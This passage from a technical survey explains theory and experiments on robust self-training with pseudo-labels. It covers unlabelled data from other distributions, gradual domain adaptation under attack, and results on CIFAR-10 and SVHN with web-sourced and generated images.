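No amount of data removes the trade-off if perturbations change the correct answer. Suppose the attacker in the regression example could add (1, 0, 0) to any input, which raises the target by 2. A consistent student would have to ignore the first feature, so its standard error would be at least 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a similar conflict in classification, where robust classifiers must give up many weakly predictive features that together make a standard classifier accurate.

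Overlapping classes have this problem even when the attack is weak, because some inputs always lie close to the best boundary. In an example from Dan and colleagues with one strong feature and 49 weak ones, the best robust classifier misclassifies 13.6% of clean inputs, compared with 9.6% for the best standard classifier. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves a similar result for linear transformers on Gaussian mixtures: except in a special case, adversarial training leaves a fixed excess error on clean inputs even with unlimited data.

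More data can make a robust learner less accurate on clean inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) analyses a linear learner that uses a feature only if its estimated mean exceeds the attacker's limit ε in magnitude. Suppose a feature has mean 1 and noise of standard deviation 2, and ε = 1.5. After one example, the learner gives the feature a weight of the correct sign with probability 40% and of the wrong sign with probability 11%. After 100 examples, the estimated mean is almost always below ε, so the learner ignores the feature because the attacker could reverse it, and loses its benefit on clean inputs. Extra examples with accurate pseudo-labels would have the same effect.

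If the family of classifiers is flexible enough, robustness to small perturbations requires only a small loss of clean accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best robust boundary between two overlapping classes with the best standard one. For perturbations of size ε, the two boundaries lie at most order ε apart within any bounded region if the standard boundary is smooth, and at most order √ε apart if it has corners. Both classes are almost equally likely near the standard boundary, so moving it by a distance s adds only about s² to the standard error. The best robust boundary therefore adds at most order ε² to the standard error if the standard boundary is smooth, and at most order ε if it has corners.

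Morris and colleagues extend their bounds to finite labelled samples, but the number of examples these bounds require grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d), where d is the number of features. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constant factors.

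## What if the unlabelled data come from another distribution?

Because the bounds require so many examples, cheap unlabelled data are attractive, and the cheapest images come from the web. These images rarely follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. Some show none of the classes, and others show the classes in different light or against different backgrounds.

Inequality (A) still holds, but only on the distribution that supplies the unlabelled inputs. If a student's robust error is 5% there, its robust error on another distribution is at most 5% plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This bound is rarely useful for data with many features. If two Gaussian distributions have 3,072 features and their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each feature, their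 total variation distance is 99.4%. A useful guarantee requires a more specific assumption about how the distributions differ.

It also matters which distribution the student will be used on. In robust self-training as described so far, this is the distribution of the labelled data. In domain adaptation, the student will be used on the distribution of the unlabelled data, called the target domain, and the labels come from a different source domain.

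### Irrelevant inputs

Carmon and colleagues extend their Gaussian model to the case where only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class. The rest are pure noise centred at the origin. In the student's average, an irrelevant input adds noise but no copy of μ, so the weight vector becomes

θ = αγμ + δ,

where γ is the correlation between pseudo-labels and true labels among the relevant inputs. The signal shrinks by a factor of α and the noise stays the same. In the formula for the signal ratio, α²ñ therefore takes the place of ñ, and the student needs 288ε²σ²/α² unlabelled inputs to reach a robust error of one in a thousand. Of these, 288ε²σ²/α are relevant, which is 1/α times as many as it would need if it had only relevant ones.

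In the earlier example, a teacher with a standard error of 16% produced a robust student from about 52,000 inputs. If only a tenth of the inputs are relevant, the student needs about 5.2 million, of which 520,000 are relevant. The pseudo-label of an irrelevant input is effectively a coin toss, so this mixture is as hard to learn from as purely relevant data with 46.6% of the pseudo-labels wrong.

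Carmon and colleagues also prove that the factor 1/α² is correct for this algorithm. If all entries of μ are equal and the student has fewer than cε²σ²/α² unlabelled inputs, for a small constant c, its robust error is close to chance. A learner that can recognise irrelevant inputs needs fewer unlabelled inputs. Suppose a filter retains 90% of the relevant inputs and 10% of the irrelevant ones, regardless of their noise. With α = 0.1, it retains 18% of all inputs and 90% of the signal, so the learner has to collect only 22% as many inputs as before (0.18/0.9²), or about 1.2 million. Carmon and colleagues filtered their data in this way, using an image classifier to select their 500,000 images from a much larger collection.

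Irrelevant inputs may also cluster around their own centre. Carmon and colleagues note that similar results hold if that centre's direction is nearly perpendicular to μ. Such inputs make the student learn more slowly but do not bias it towards a wrong boundary.

### Classes in a different place

Unlabelled inputs can mislead the student if they form two classes of their own in different positions. Deng and colleagues let the labelled classes have means μ₁ and μ₂ and the unlabelled ones μ̃₁ and μ̃₂, and measure the mismatch by

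Δ = max{ ‖μ̃₁ − μ₁‖, ‖μ̃₂ − μ₂‖ } / ‖μ̃₁ − μ̃₂‖.

If Δ is below a constant of at most 1/4, then a constant number of labels and order ε²√d·log d unlabelled inputs provably give a robust error of at most 1%. This guarantee assumes that the noise is at most of order d^¼, that the class means are of order √d apart, and that neither unlabelled class is rare. If Δ may be 1/2 or more, the robust error is at least 49% in the worst case.

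Both figures follow from a short calculation. Suppose the student has learned μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ exactly and puts its boundary halfway between them. If they are a distance D apart, each is D/2 from the boundary. The mean of a labelled class is at most ΔD from its counterpart, so it is on the correct side of the boundary by at least (1/2 − Δ)D. At Δ = 1/2 it can lie on the boundary itself. In Carmon and colleagues' scaling, D is 2√d and an attack moves an input towards the boundary by at most ε√d. The student therefore withstands attacks with ε below 1 − 2Δ, apart from a small allowance for noise. This limit is 1/2 when Δ = 1/4.

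The pseudo-labels can also fail. If both unlabelled classes are shifted towards the positive side by 0.6 of the distance between them, both lie on the positive side of the teacher's boundary, and almost every pseudo-label is positive. But a large Δ does not always cause failure. Unlabelled classes centred at μ/3 and −μ/3 have Δ = 1 relative to labelled classes centred at μ and −μ, but the difference between their centres is still parallel to μ, so enough unlabelled data would still produce a good student.

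Foreign data can be better than native data. Deng and colleagues prove that the robust error with foreign data is no higher than with native data when the labelled class mean is 2ε in every feature and the unlabelled class mean is ε. The two means have the same direction, so with unlimited data the students trained on foreign and native data converge to the same classifier. A real gain requires features of unequal strength. In the earlier example from Dan and colleagues, with one strong feature and 49 weak ones, a student that averages native inputs with correct labels approaches a robust error of 20%. If the foreign data have a mean of 1 in the strong feature and 0 in all the others, the student's weights on the weak features shrink towards zero, and its robust error on native inputs approaches 16%.

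In another result by Deng and colleagues, the unlabelled data come from classes that may lie far from the labelled ones but differ from each other in the same m features. Photographs of dogs could help to distinguish breeds of cat, because eyes and ears matter for both. The learner uses the unlabelled inputs only to find these features, then trains on the labelled examples with all other features removed. The number of labels needed for robustness then grows with √m instead of √d, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10¹⁰ and m = 100, this reduces the number by a factor of about 10,000.

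To test data from another distribution in practice, Deng and colleagues collected 500,000 images within hours by searching the web for keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 predicted the keyword's class for only 68% of them. Robust self-training with these images still reached 58.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for training on the labelled images alone with Zhang and colleagues' robust loss. Carmon and colleagues' more carefully selected images gave about 63%. On SVHN, Deng and colleagues added noise to the unlabelled images, and the gain in robustness shrank as the noise grew.

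### An attacker who shifts the whole distribution

Najafi and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, and the mismatch arises when an attacker later shifts it. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The attacker may choose any distribution within distance ε of the original, and so can move every input by up to ε, or leave some inputs unchanged and move others further.

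In training, a price replaces the limit on distance. The adversarial loss φ(x, y) is the largest value, over all x′, of the loss at x′ minus k times the distance from x to x′. For a labelled example, the learner uses φ(x, y) directly. For an unlabelled input, it computes φ for every possible label and combines the results into

(1/λ) · log( average over y of e^(λφ(x, y)) ).

The objective is the average of these values over all examples, plus the constant kε.

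The parameter λ controls how much the learner relies on its own predictions. For example, an input's two possible labels might have adversarial losses of 0.2 and 2.2. At λ = −∞, the combined loss is 0.2, which amounts to using a hard pseudo-label. At λ = −1, it is 0.77, and training gives the labels weights of 88% and 12%, respectively. At λ = 0, it is the plain average, 1.2. At λ = +∞, it is 2.2, because the learner uses the label with the higher loss.

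Najafi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's expected loss under the worst allowed shift is at most

training objective + 2B√( log(1/δ) / 2n ) + 2C.

Here B is an upper limit on the loss, n is the total number of examples, and C measures how flexible the family of classifiers is under attack. For two classes, C is of order √(VC/n). The bound holds only if the labelled share of the data is at least the minimum supervision ratio, which depends on the family of classifiers, the distribution and λ.

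The threshold is needed because an optimistic learner can underestimate its loss. If λ = −∞ and the classifier is confidently wrong about a group of unlabelled inputs, the objective records a loss of 0.2 for each instead of the true 2.2. Labelled examples are needed to reveal such mistakes, but fewer labelled examples are enough if the inputs carry a lot of information about the labels, as under the cluster assumption. With λ = +∞, the objective never understates the true loss, so the threshold falls to zero.

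Some λ therefore always satisfies the condition, but the resulting bound may be useless. A two-class classifier can't have a small logarithmic loss for both labels of the same input, since the larger loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If 1% of the data have labels and λ = +∞, the objective is therefore at least 0.68, barely below the 0.69 that a classifier achieves by guessing. A useful bound requires a smaller λ, but the threshold then depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner can't check whether λ meets it.

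### Foreign inputs as a constraint

*Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues, 2023) applies the same adversarial loss φ to unlabelled inputs from a distribution at Wasserstein distance ρ from the labelled one. Instead of using a separate teacher, the method labels each unlabelled input x with the classifier's own current prediction, f(x). It minimises the average of φ(x, y) over the labelled examples plus a multiple of the average of φ(x, f(x)) over the unlabelled inputs. The second average is large when many unlabelled inputs lie near the boundary, so the out-of-domain inputs only keep the boundary away from regions where they are dense, much as a consistency penalty does.

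For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, n labelled examples and ñ unlabelled inputs, they prove that the student's robust loss exceeds the lowest of any linear classifier by at most the order of

k√( (d/n) · [ ρ(‖μ‖² + σ²) + √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (ñ + n) ) ] ) + √( log(1/δ)/n ).

With labels alone, the usual bound is of order √(d/n). Adding unlabelled data multiplies this bound by the square root of the expression in square brackets, which is small when there are many unlabelled inputs and the shift is slight. The part containing ρ does not shrink as ñ grows, so it limits how much data from another distribution can help.

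Saberi and colleagues use a similar theorem, which bounds the standard error, to show that their method improves on the usual bound if ρ is at most of order d/n and ñ is at least of order n²/d. Ignoring constant factors, 200 features and 1,000 labels would allow a shift of at most 0.2 and require at least 5,000 unlabelled inputs. The tolerable shift shrinks as the number of labels grows, because a learner that already has an accurate boundary gains less from inputs from another distribution and can lose more.

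The last term of the bound depends only on the labels. Reducing it to 1% with δ = 5% takes about 30,000 labels, again ignoring constants, whereas Carmon and colleagues needed 10. Saberi and colleagues need more because they also cover classes that overlap heavily.

In a simulation with 200 features, training on 10 labelled inputs gave an accuracy of 59%. Adding 10,000 unlabelled inputs raised it to 82% if they came from the same distribution and to 81% if their mean was shifted by half the length of μ. Adding 3,000 unlabelled images of lymph nodes from another data set to 50 labelled images of colon tissue raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. These experiments did not include an attack, so they support the theorem on standard error only.

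### Gradual shift

In domain adaptation, the student must work on the target domain, which can differ so much from the source that the teacher mislabels nearly all of its inputs. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) assumes that unlabelled data are also available from a sequence of intermediate domains. The teacher labels inputs from the first, a student learns from these pseudo-labels, and this student becomes the teacher for the next domain.

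They analyse linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most R. The ramp loss of an example is 0 if the true class has a score of at least 1, it is 1 if the prediction is wrong, and it falls in a straight line in between. Each class may change from one domain to the next only in such a way that every input moves by at most ρ, where ρ is less than 1/R, and the proportions of the classes stay the same. Let L(t) be the teacher's average ramp loss on the old domain and L* the lowest achievable on the new one. The student's loss on the new domain is then at most

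L* + 2/(1 − ρR) · L(t),

plus a sampling error of order 1/√n for n unlabelled inputs.

The proof first bounds the teacher's error on the new domain. Moving an input by ρ changes its score by at most ρR. So if the teacher mislabels an input after the move, that input's score for the true class was at most ρR before the move, and its ramp loss was at least 1 − ρR. The teacher therefore mislabels at most a fraction L(t)/(1 − ρR) of the new domain. The factor of 2 arises as it does in the earlier bound rob(f*) + 2 err(t).

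These factors multiply from domain to domain. If ρR = 0.2 and the first classifier has a loss of 0.1%, the bound is 24% after five domains and exceeds 100% after seven. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially, roughly doubling every two domains, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Self-training directly on the target can be worse. In another of their examples, a classifier with zero loss on the source is wrong on every input two domains later, and training on its own pseudo-labels cannot correct it.

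The growth is a worst case. Kumar and colleagues prove that a student that starts close to the best classifier exactly recovers the best classifier in every domain when each class is a round Gaussian cloud that moves slowly enough. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and exact optimisation.

The results are for standard error, but the first step of the proof also applies to attacks if the classifier is linear and its weight vector has Euclidean norm at most R. An attacker who moves an input by a Euclidean distance r then changes its score by at most rR. When rR is less than 1, the robust error is therefore at most the student's ramp loss divided by 1 − rR. For example, if the loss is 2% and r is 1/(2R), the robust error is at most 4%. The argument does not cover other classifiers.

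Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks. Rotating MNIST contains handwritten digits turned by angles that increase from 0 to 60 degrees. Portraits contains a century of American school yearbook photographs, which the classifier sorts by gender.

| Training | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
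| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

How far each input moves between domains matters more than how similar the distributions are overall. When the intermediate domains mixed upright digits with a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy. Each domain resembled the previous one, but individual digits had to jump by about 55 degrees. In a separate comparison on Rotating MNIST, soft labels gave 44% accuracy and hard labels 84%. A student can fit its teacher's soft labels perfectly by copying the teacher, so they provide no training signal to adapt.

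### Adversarial self-training across domains

Shi and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, train each student adversarially on its teacher's pseudo-labels. Their bound allows more than two classes and neural networks. After T domains, the student's robust error on the target is at most

M₀ + κ₁ + … + κ_T + sampling terms,

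where M₀ is the source classifier's robust margin loss, which also counts correct predictions with small score margins. Each κ is the sum of three quantities:

- the discrepancy between consecutive domains, which is the most by which any classifier's disagreement with the teacher can rise from one to the next
- the lowest robust margin loss against the pseudo-labels that any classifier in the family can achieve
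- the lowest total loss that a single classifier can achieve on both domains with their true labels

The sampling terms shrink with the number of inputs per domain but grow about in proportion to T.

Each step applies (A) to the new domain. The second quantity bounds how well the student can fit the pseudo-labels, and the other two bound how much the teacher's standard error rises when the domain changes. The sum need not be smaller than Kumar and colleagues' product, because a teacher's mistakes can also raise the lowest loss against its pseudo-labels. κ can therefore grow with the error from earlier domains, as it must in the example with exponential growth.

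Shi and Liu found that adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean inputs, and they explain this with a single-feature model. The two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation less than μ, and the best threshold is 0. The teacher's threshold is at w because the domain has shifted. Ordinary training on unlimited pseudo-labels reproduces w exactly. Adversarial training with radius ε moves the threshold ε closer to 0, or all the way to 0 if w is within ε of it.

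A threshold b within ε of w makes a robust error against the pseudo-labels on exactly the inputs between b − ε and b + ε. Minimizing the student's robust error therefore means choosing the interval that contains the fewest inputs, and the density is lowest halfway between the classes. For μ = 2, a standard deviation of 1, w = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.2 and the standard error falls from 3.7% to 2.5%. The lowest possible standard error is 2.3%. This improvement relies on the cluster assumption and would disappear if the density were not lowest near the true boundary.

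They also give a more general argument, which is weaker. For any classifier f and a finite set of possible inputs, they prove that

err(f) ≤ rob(f; t) + Ψ.

The gap Ψ comes from a variant of the subset-sum problem, which involves choosing numbers whose sum is as close as possible to a given total. The total is err(f), and the numbers are the probabilities of the pseudo-labelled inputs. The selection must include every consistent input on which f disagrees with the pseudo-label and exclude every consistent input on which f agrees with it. Inconsistent inputs are optional. A larger attack radius makes more inputs optional, so Ψ falls or stays the same.

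But rob(f; t) also rises. Suppose f is wrong on 10 inputs out of 100 but disagrees with the pseudo-labels on only 4. Without an attack, the bound is 4 + 6 = 10. If f is inconsistent on 3 other inputs, the bound is 7 + 3 = 10. If f is inconsistent on 8 others, the bound is 12 + 0 = 12. For a given classifier, the adversarial version is no better here. Any advantage has to come from adversarial training producing a different classifier, as it does in the model with one feature.

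The experiments give more direct support. Given the same pseudo-labels, adversarial training produced higher clean accuracy than standard training on Rotating MNIST, except in the earliest domains, where the pseudo-labels were almost all correct. The table shows the final results. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on Rotating MNIST and up to 0.031 on Portraits.

| Data set | Self-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
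|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating MNIST | Standard | 90.06% | 6.00% |
| Rotating MNIST | Adversarial throughout | 90.59% | 83.54% |
| Rotating MNIST | Adversarial from the best starting domain | 97.15% | 90.44% |
| Portraits | Standard | 82.03% | 40.23% |
| Portraits | Adversarial throughout | 84.76% | 77.63% |
| Portraits | Adversarial from the best starting domain | 86.04% | 77.25% |

Shi and Liu chose the best starting domain with validation data from the target, which requires labels that a learner in this setting lacks. These students also discarded only the least confident 5% of inputs at each step, while the others discarded 10%. In the fairer comparison, which uses adversarial training throughout, most of the gain in robustness remains, but the gain in clean accuracy on Rotating MNIST falls from 7.1 points to 0.5.

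All the accuracies under attack were measured using projected gradient descent with 20 steps. A stronger attack could lower them, and Shi and Liu's theorem does not rule this out, because nobody can compute its third quantity without true labels from every domain.

Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse how many inputs to discard. Their bound has separate terms for rejecting inputs and for errors in the remaining pseudo-labels, as well as terms for shift, sample size and regularisation. Keeping a fixed percentage of the most confident inputs directly controls the rejection term. They prove that, under mild conditions, the rejection and pseudo-label terms accumulate only logarithmically over the rounds. For the pseudo-label term, the analysis assumes that confidence is a good guide to correctness or that few inputs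 lie near the decision boundary. The bound applies to ordinary error and does not cover attacks.

### Adapting in one step under attack

Without intermediate domains, the learner has to go directly from source to target. Three recent bounds cover attacks in this setting.

*DART* (2024) bounds the target loss under attack using three terms: the loss on the source, the divergence between the source and a worst-case version of the target, and the lowest total loss that a single classifier can achieve on both. A learner can estimate the first two without target labels, but not the third, because which class has which label can't be determined from unlabelled inputs alone.

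*TAROT* (2025) uses a measure of discrepancy between source and target that includes the attack. It also gives a bound for pseudo-labelling alone. A student minimises this bound by learning to predict, even under attack, the labels that a fixed, non-robust teacher gives the target data. Because the teacher is fixed, the student is less likely to reinforce its own early mistakes, but wrong pseudo-labels become more common as the target domain grows more complex. The method therefore combines pseudo-labels with training that aligns the two domains.

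*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) bounds the error on clean and attacked target inputs together. It compares the student with an ideal target classifier and applies the triangle inequality, much as (A) does with the teacher. In practice, a classifier from ordinary domain adaptation replaces the ideal one, so the student's error still depends on that classifier's mistakes.

In *SRoUDA*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured how much those mistakes can reduce accuracy. On one task from Office-31, a standard benchmark for domain adaptation, a classifier trained by ordinary adaptation was 94.5% accurate on clean inputs and 0% accurate under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training on its pseudo-labels raised accuracy under attack to 62.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 75.8%. Zhu and colleagues then kept adjusting the teacher during training, according to how well the student classified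 the labelled source images, and reached 96.0% on clean inputs and 84.7% under attack. Averaged over all six tasks, their students reached 87.3% on clean inputs, slightly below the 88.9% of ordinary adaptation, and 75.8% under attack.

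## Do experiments show the gains that the theory predicts?

The theory predicts that robustness needs far more inputs than ordinary accuracy, that pseudo-labels work almost as well as true labels, and that irrelevant inputs slow a student model's learning but don't prevent it. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in 2019.

### Extra images with and without labels

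Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by keyword searches of the web. People sorted and labelled a small part of that collection by hand to make CIFAR-10. The teacher classified 96.0% of clean test images correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the student classified 62.5% of test images correctly under the strongest attack Carmon's team tried. Training with Zhang and colleagues' robust loss on the labelled images alone reached 55.4%.

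In ordinary training, the same 500,000 images raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. This fits the prediction that a shortage of data limits robustness more than accuracy, although ordinary training had only 4 points left to gain.

Altered copies of the labelled images did not have the same effect as new, unlabelled images. AutoAugment, which trains on automatically chosen distortions, raises the clean accuracy of a network of this type trained in the ordinary way from 96.0% to 97.4%. In adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 47.4% with AutoAugment and 47.5% without it. With or without AutoAugment, the network overfitted and its accuracy under attack fell towards the end of training, which did not happen with the unlabelled images.

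Both groups also hid labels they had so that they could compare pseudo-labels with true ones. The table shows accuracy under attack. The first two rows are from Uesato and colleagues and the third is from Carmon and colleagues.

| Data set | Radius | Labelled images | Extra images | No extra images | Extra images with pseudo-labels | Extra images with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
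| SVHN | 0.01 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

Pseudo-labels achieved 94%, 91% and 96% of the gain from true labels. The third row is an easy test, because the teacher mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra images. The first two rows are closer to the setting of the Gaussian theorem, in which a few labels produce an imperfect teacher and unlabelled inputs provide the remaining improvement.

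### What stronger attacks left of the gains

An attack can reveal some of a classifier's failures but can't prove there are no others, so a stronger attack could lower any of these figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The table compares RobustBench's results on CIFAR-10 with the lowest accuracies from 2019.

| Training | Lowest accuracy in 2019 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
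|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Uesato and colleagues, unlabelled images | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.5% |

The first three figures for 2019 come from MultiTargeted, a strong attack that Uesato and colleagues used alongside a weaker 20-step attack. With a network the same size as Zhang and colleagues', 200,000 unlabelled images improved accuracy by 5.1 points under the weaker attack but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. Most of their final gain of 3.7 points came with deeper networks.

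The gain of Carmon and colleagues over Zhang and colleagues shrank less, from 7.1 points to 6.5 under AutoAttack. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) repeated the experiment on SVHN with 531,000 extra images. Adding pseudo-labelled images raised accuracy by 10.4 points under projected gradient descent and by 7.0 points, from 68.3% to 75.3%, under AutoAttack.

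The SVHN figures fit the idea that unlabelled data mainly make a classifier more consistent, but the CIFAR-10 figures do not. On SVHN, boundary error (the part of robust error that is not standard error) fell by 4.3 points and standard error by 2.7. On CIFAR-10, boundary error fell by only 1.7 points, from 31.8% to 30.2%, while standard error fell by 4.8. The exact split depends on the settings of the robust loss, which can trade one kind of error for the other, but most of the robustness gained on CIFAR-10 in 2019 came from better predictions on clean images.

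### How good the teacher has to be

In the Gaussian model, a mediocre teacher is good enough if the student has plenty of unlabelled inputs. Carmon and colleagues tested this by training the teacher on fewer CIFAR-10 labels and adding the remaining images to the unlabelled set. With 8,000 labels, the student was more robust than Zhang and colleagues' network trained on all 50,000. With 2,000 labels, it was only about 2 points less robust than that network. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher than its teacher's, so it must have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, which is possible under the expansion theorem.

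Uesato and colleagues varied the teacher's error rate from 7% to 48%. The student's accuracy under attack barely changed up to an error rate of 23%. At 48%, accuracy under attack was still 6.3 points higher than the best result without unlabelled data. Students from ordinary self-training were much more sensitive to teacher error, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional point.

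The teacher's mistakes matter less for robustness because they are a small part of the student's robust error. By (A), a teacher with a 4% error rate can account for at most 4 points of the difference between the student's error against true labels and its error against pseudo-labels, while the CIFAR-10 student's robust error under AutoAttack was 40.5%.

However, these experiments used more human labelling than the label counts include. Carmon and colleagues chose their 500,000 images with a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, even for the experiment with 2,000 labels. They argue that a slightly worse selection would change little, but they did not repeat the selection with fewer labels.

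Experiments that hide the labels of CIFAR-10 images still rely on human selection, because people had already removed drawings, images with several objects and images from other classes. When Uesato and colleagues replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with images from the web, accuracy under attack fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. This was still 16 points higher than without unlabelled images.

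### Quantity and relevance

In the Gaussian model, if a share α of ñ unlabelled inputs is relevant, the student learns as much as it would from α²ñ relevant ones. A set of 500,000 images should therefore be as useful as 320,000 relevant ones if 80% of the set is relevant, as useful as 125,000 if half is, and useless if none is.

Carmon and colleagues replaced some or all of their unlabelled set with random images from the same web collection, which rarely show any of the ten classes. With 80% relevant images, the student was about as robust as with the original set. With 50%, it still gained noticeably, and with none the gain was negligible. In a separate experiment with a larger network, 100,000 images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000. These results roughly agree with the formula, which predicts that a half-relevant set helps slightly more than 100,000 relevant images.

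The experiments showed diminishing returns from more data, but the trend is uncertain. The student trained with 40,000 unlabelled images was less robust than a model trained without any, probably because the training settings did not suit such a small set.

Adding more unlabelled images can also reduce accuracy. Uesato and colleagues ranked web images by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised them. When they expanded their set from the top 200,000 to the top 500,000, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, and clean accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of irrelevant images.

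The Gaussian formula allows for this. If all of the first 200,000 images are relevant, expanding the set to 500,000 helps only if more than about 316,000 are relevant, since 316,000²/500,000 is about 200,000. This requires more than about 39% of the 300,000 additional images to be relevant.

Carmon and colleagues avoided the problem by training their selection classifier to recognise an eleventh class, for images that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other images with 93.8% accuracy. For each of the ten classes, they selected the 50,000 images that it assigned to that class with the highest confidence. They estimate that 90% to 95% of the selected images were relevant, although many of those selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

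### Gains that no attack can reverse

Certificates do not depend on a particular attack. Carmon and colleagues obtained them with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. They trained students by penalising changes in prediction under random noise instead of under attack. For each test image, they used 10,000 noisy copies with a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and each certificate had a failure probability of 0.1%.

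A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test images that are classified correctly and have a large enough certificate, so measuring it requires true labels.

At a Euclidean radius of 0.435, the unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.9% to 80.7%. On SVHN, certified accuracy at the same radius was 65.0% without the extra images, 69.7% with pseudo-labels and 70.0% with true labels. The certified gains follow the same pattern as the gains against attacks, but do not depend on the strength of any attack.

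However, this radius is much smaller than the main CIFAR-10 benchmark requires. A ball of radius 0.435 covers changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in all 3,072 pixel values, and covering the benchmark's 8 steps would take a radius of 1.74. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image, even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of only about 0.80. Certifying 1.74 at the same noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same prediction.

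Other methods derive certificates from the network itself, without random sampling. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 41.8% at 8 steps on CIFAR-10. Training on generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 5.3 points, and the gains were largest for networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy. One million images closed most of this gap, and ten million did no better.

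### Generated images

Since 2021, researchers have increasingly used generated images instead of images from the web. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) describes a version of robust self-training in which the learner makes its own unlabelled inputs:

1. Train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use the classifier to pseudo-label the generated images.
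3. Train a robust student on the original and generated images together.

The best generator was a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. With 100 million generated images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.1% to 66.1%. RobustBench lists two earlier models of the same architecture that reached 65.9% and 66.6% with additional real images.

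The Gaussian theory does not predict this gain. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the student received no new information about the data. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every procedure that starts from the same labelled examples, including one that first trains a generator. In the Gaussian model, the natural generator estimates the two class centres and draws new inputs around them. A student that averages these inputs only recovers the estimated centres, which the averaging rule gives directly.

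For photographs, then, unlabelled data must be partly making up for a training method that doesn't extract all the information in 50,000 images. Generated images may help because they give many more points at which training can enforce consistency. This explanation is compatible with Wei and colleagues' theory, which requires consistency over the whole distribution, not only at the training images.

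Later models used more images and better generators. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with 50 million generated images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.7% with 300 million, and 93.7% on clean images. Their model had a boundary error of 20.0% and a standard error of 6.3%, compared with 30.2% and 10.3% for the student of Carmon and colleagues. Their network was also much larger, so the images do not account for the whole improvement.

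In April 2026, this was still the highest CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench. Another model on the list scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its defence reduces that score to 73.1%. In July 2026, Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024.

The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel analysed averaged 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, with each pixel value changed by up to 4 steps, and 73.1% on clean images. These averages cover many kinds of adversarial training, so they do not show how much unlabelled data would help on ImageNet. The two 2019 papers tested their methods only on smaller images.

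It is harder to say how far the best results still depend on pseudo-labels, because RobustBench records how many synthetic images each model used but not where their labels came from. A generator that produces images of a requested class also provides their labels, so training the student doesn't require a teacher. Generated images remain common in new work, including *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026). Ghosh and colleagues still label generated images with a standard classifier.

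### Choosing images near the boundary

Training on so many images takes a lot of computation. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that generating 100 million CIFAR-10 images would take 16 days on one A100 processor, before any adversarial training. They therefore looked for a small subset that would make the student almost as robust as training on the full set would.

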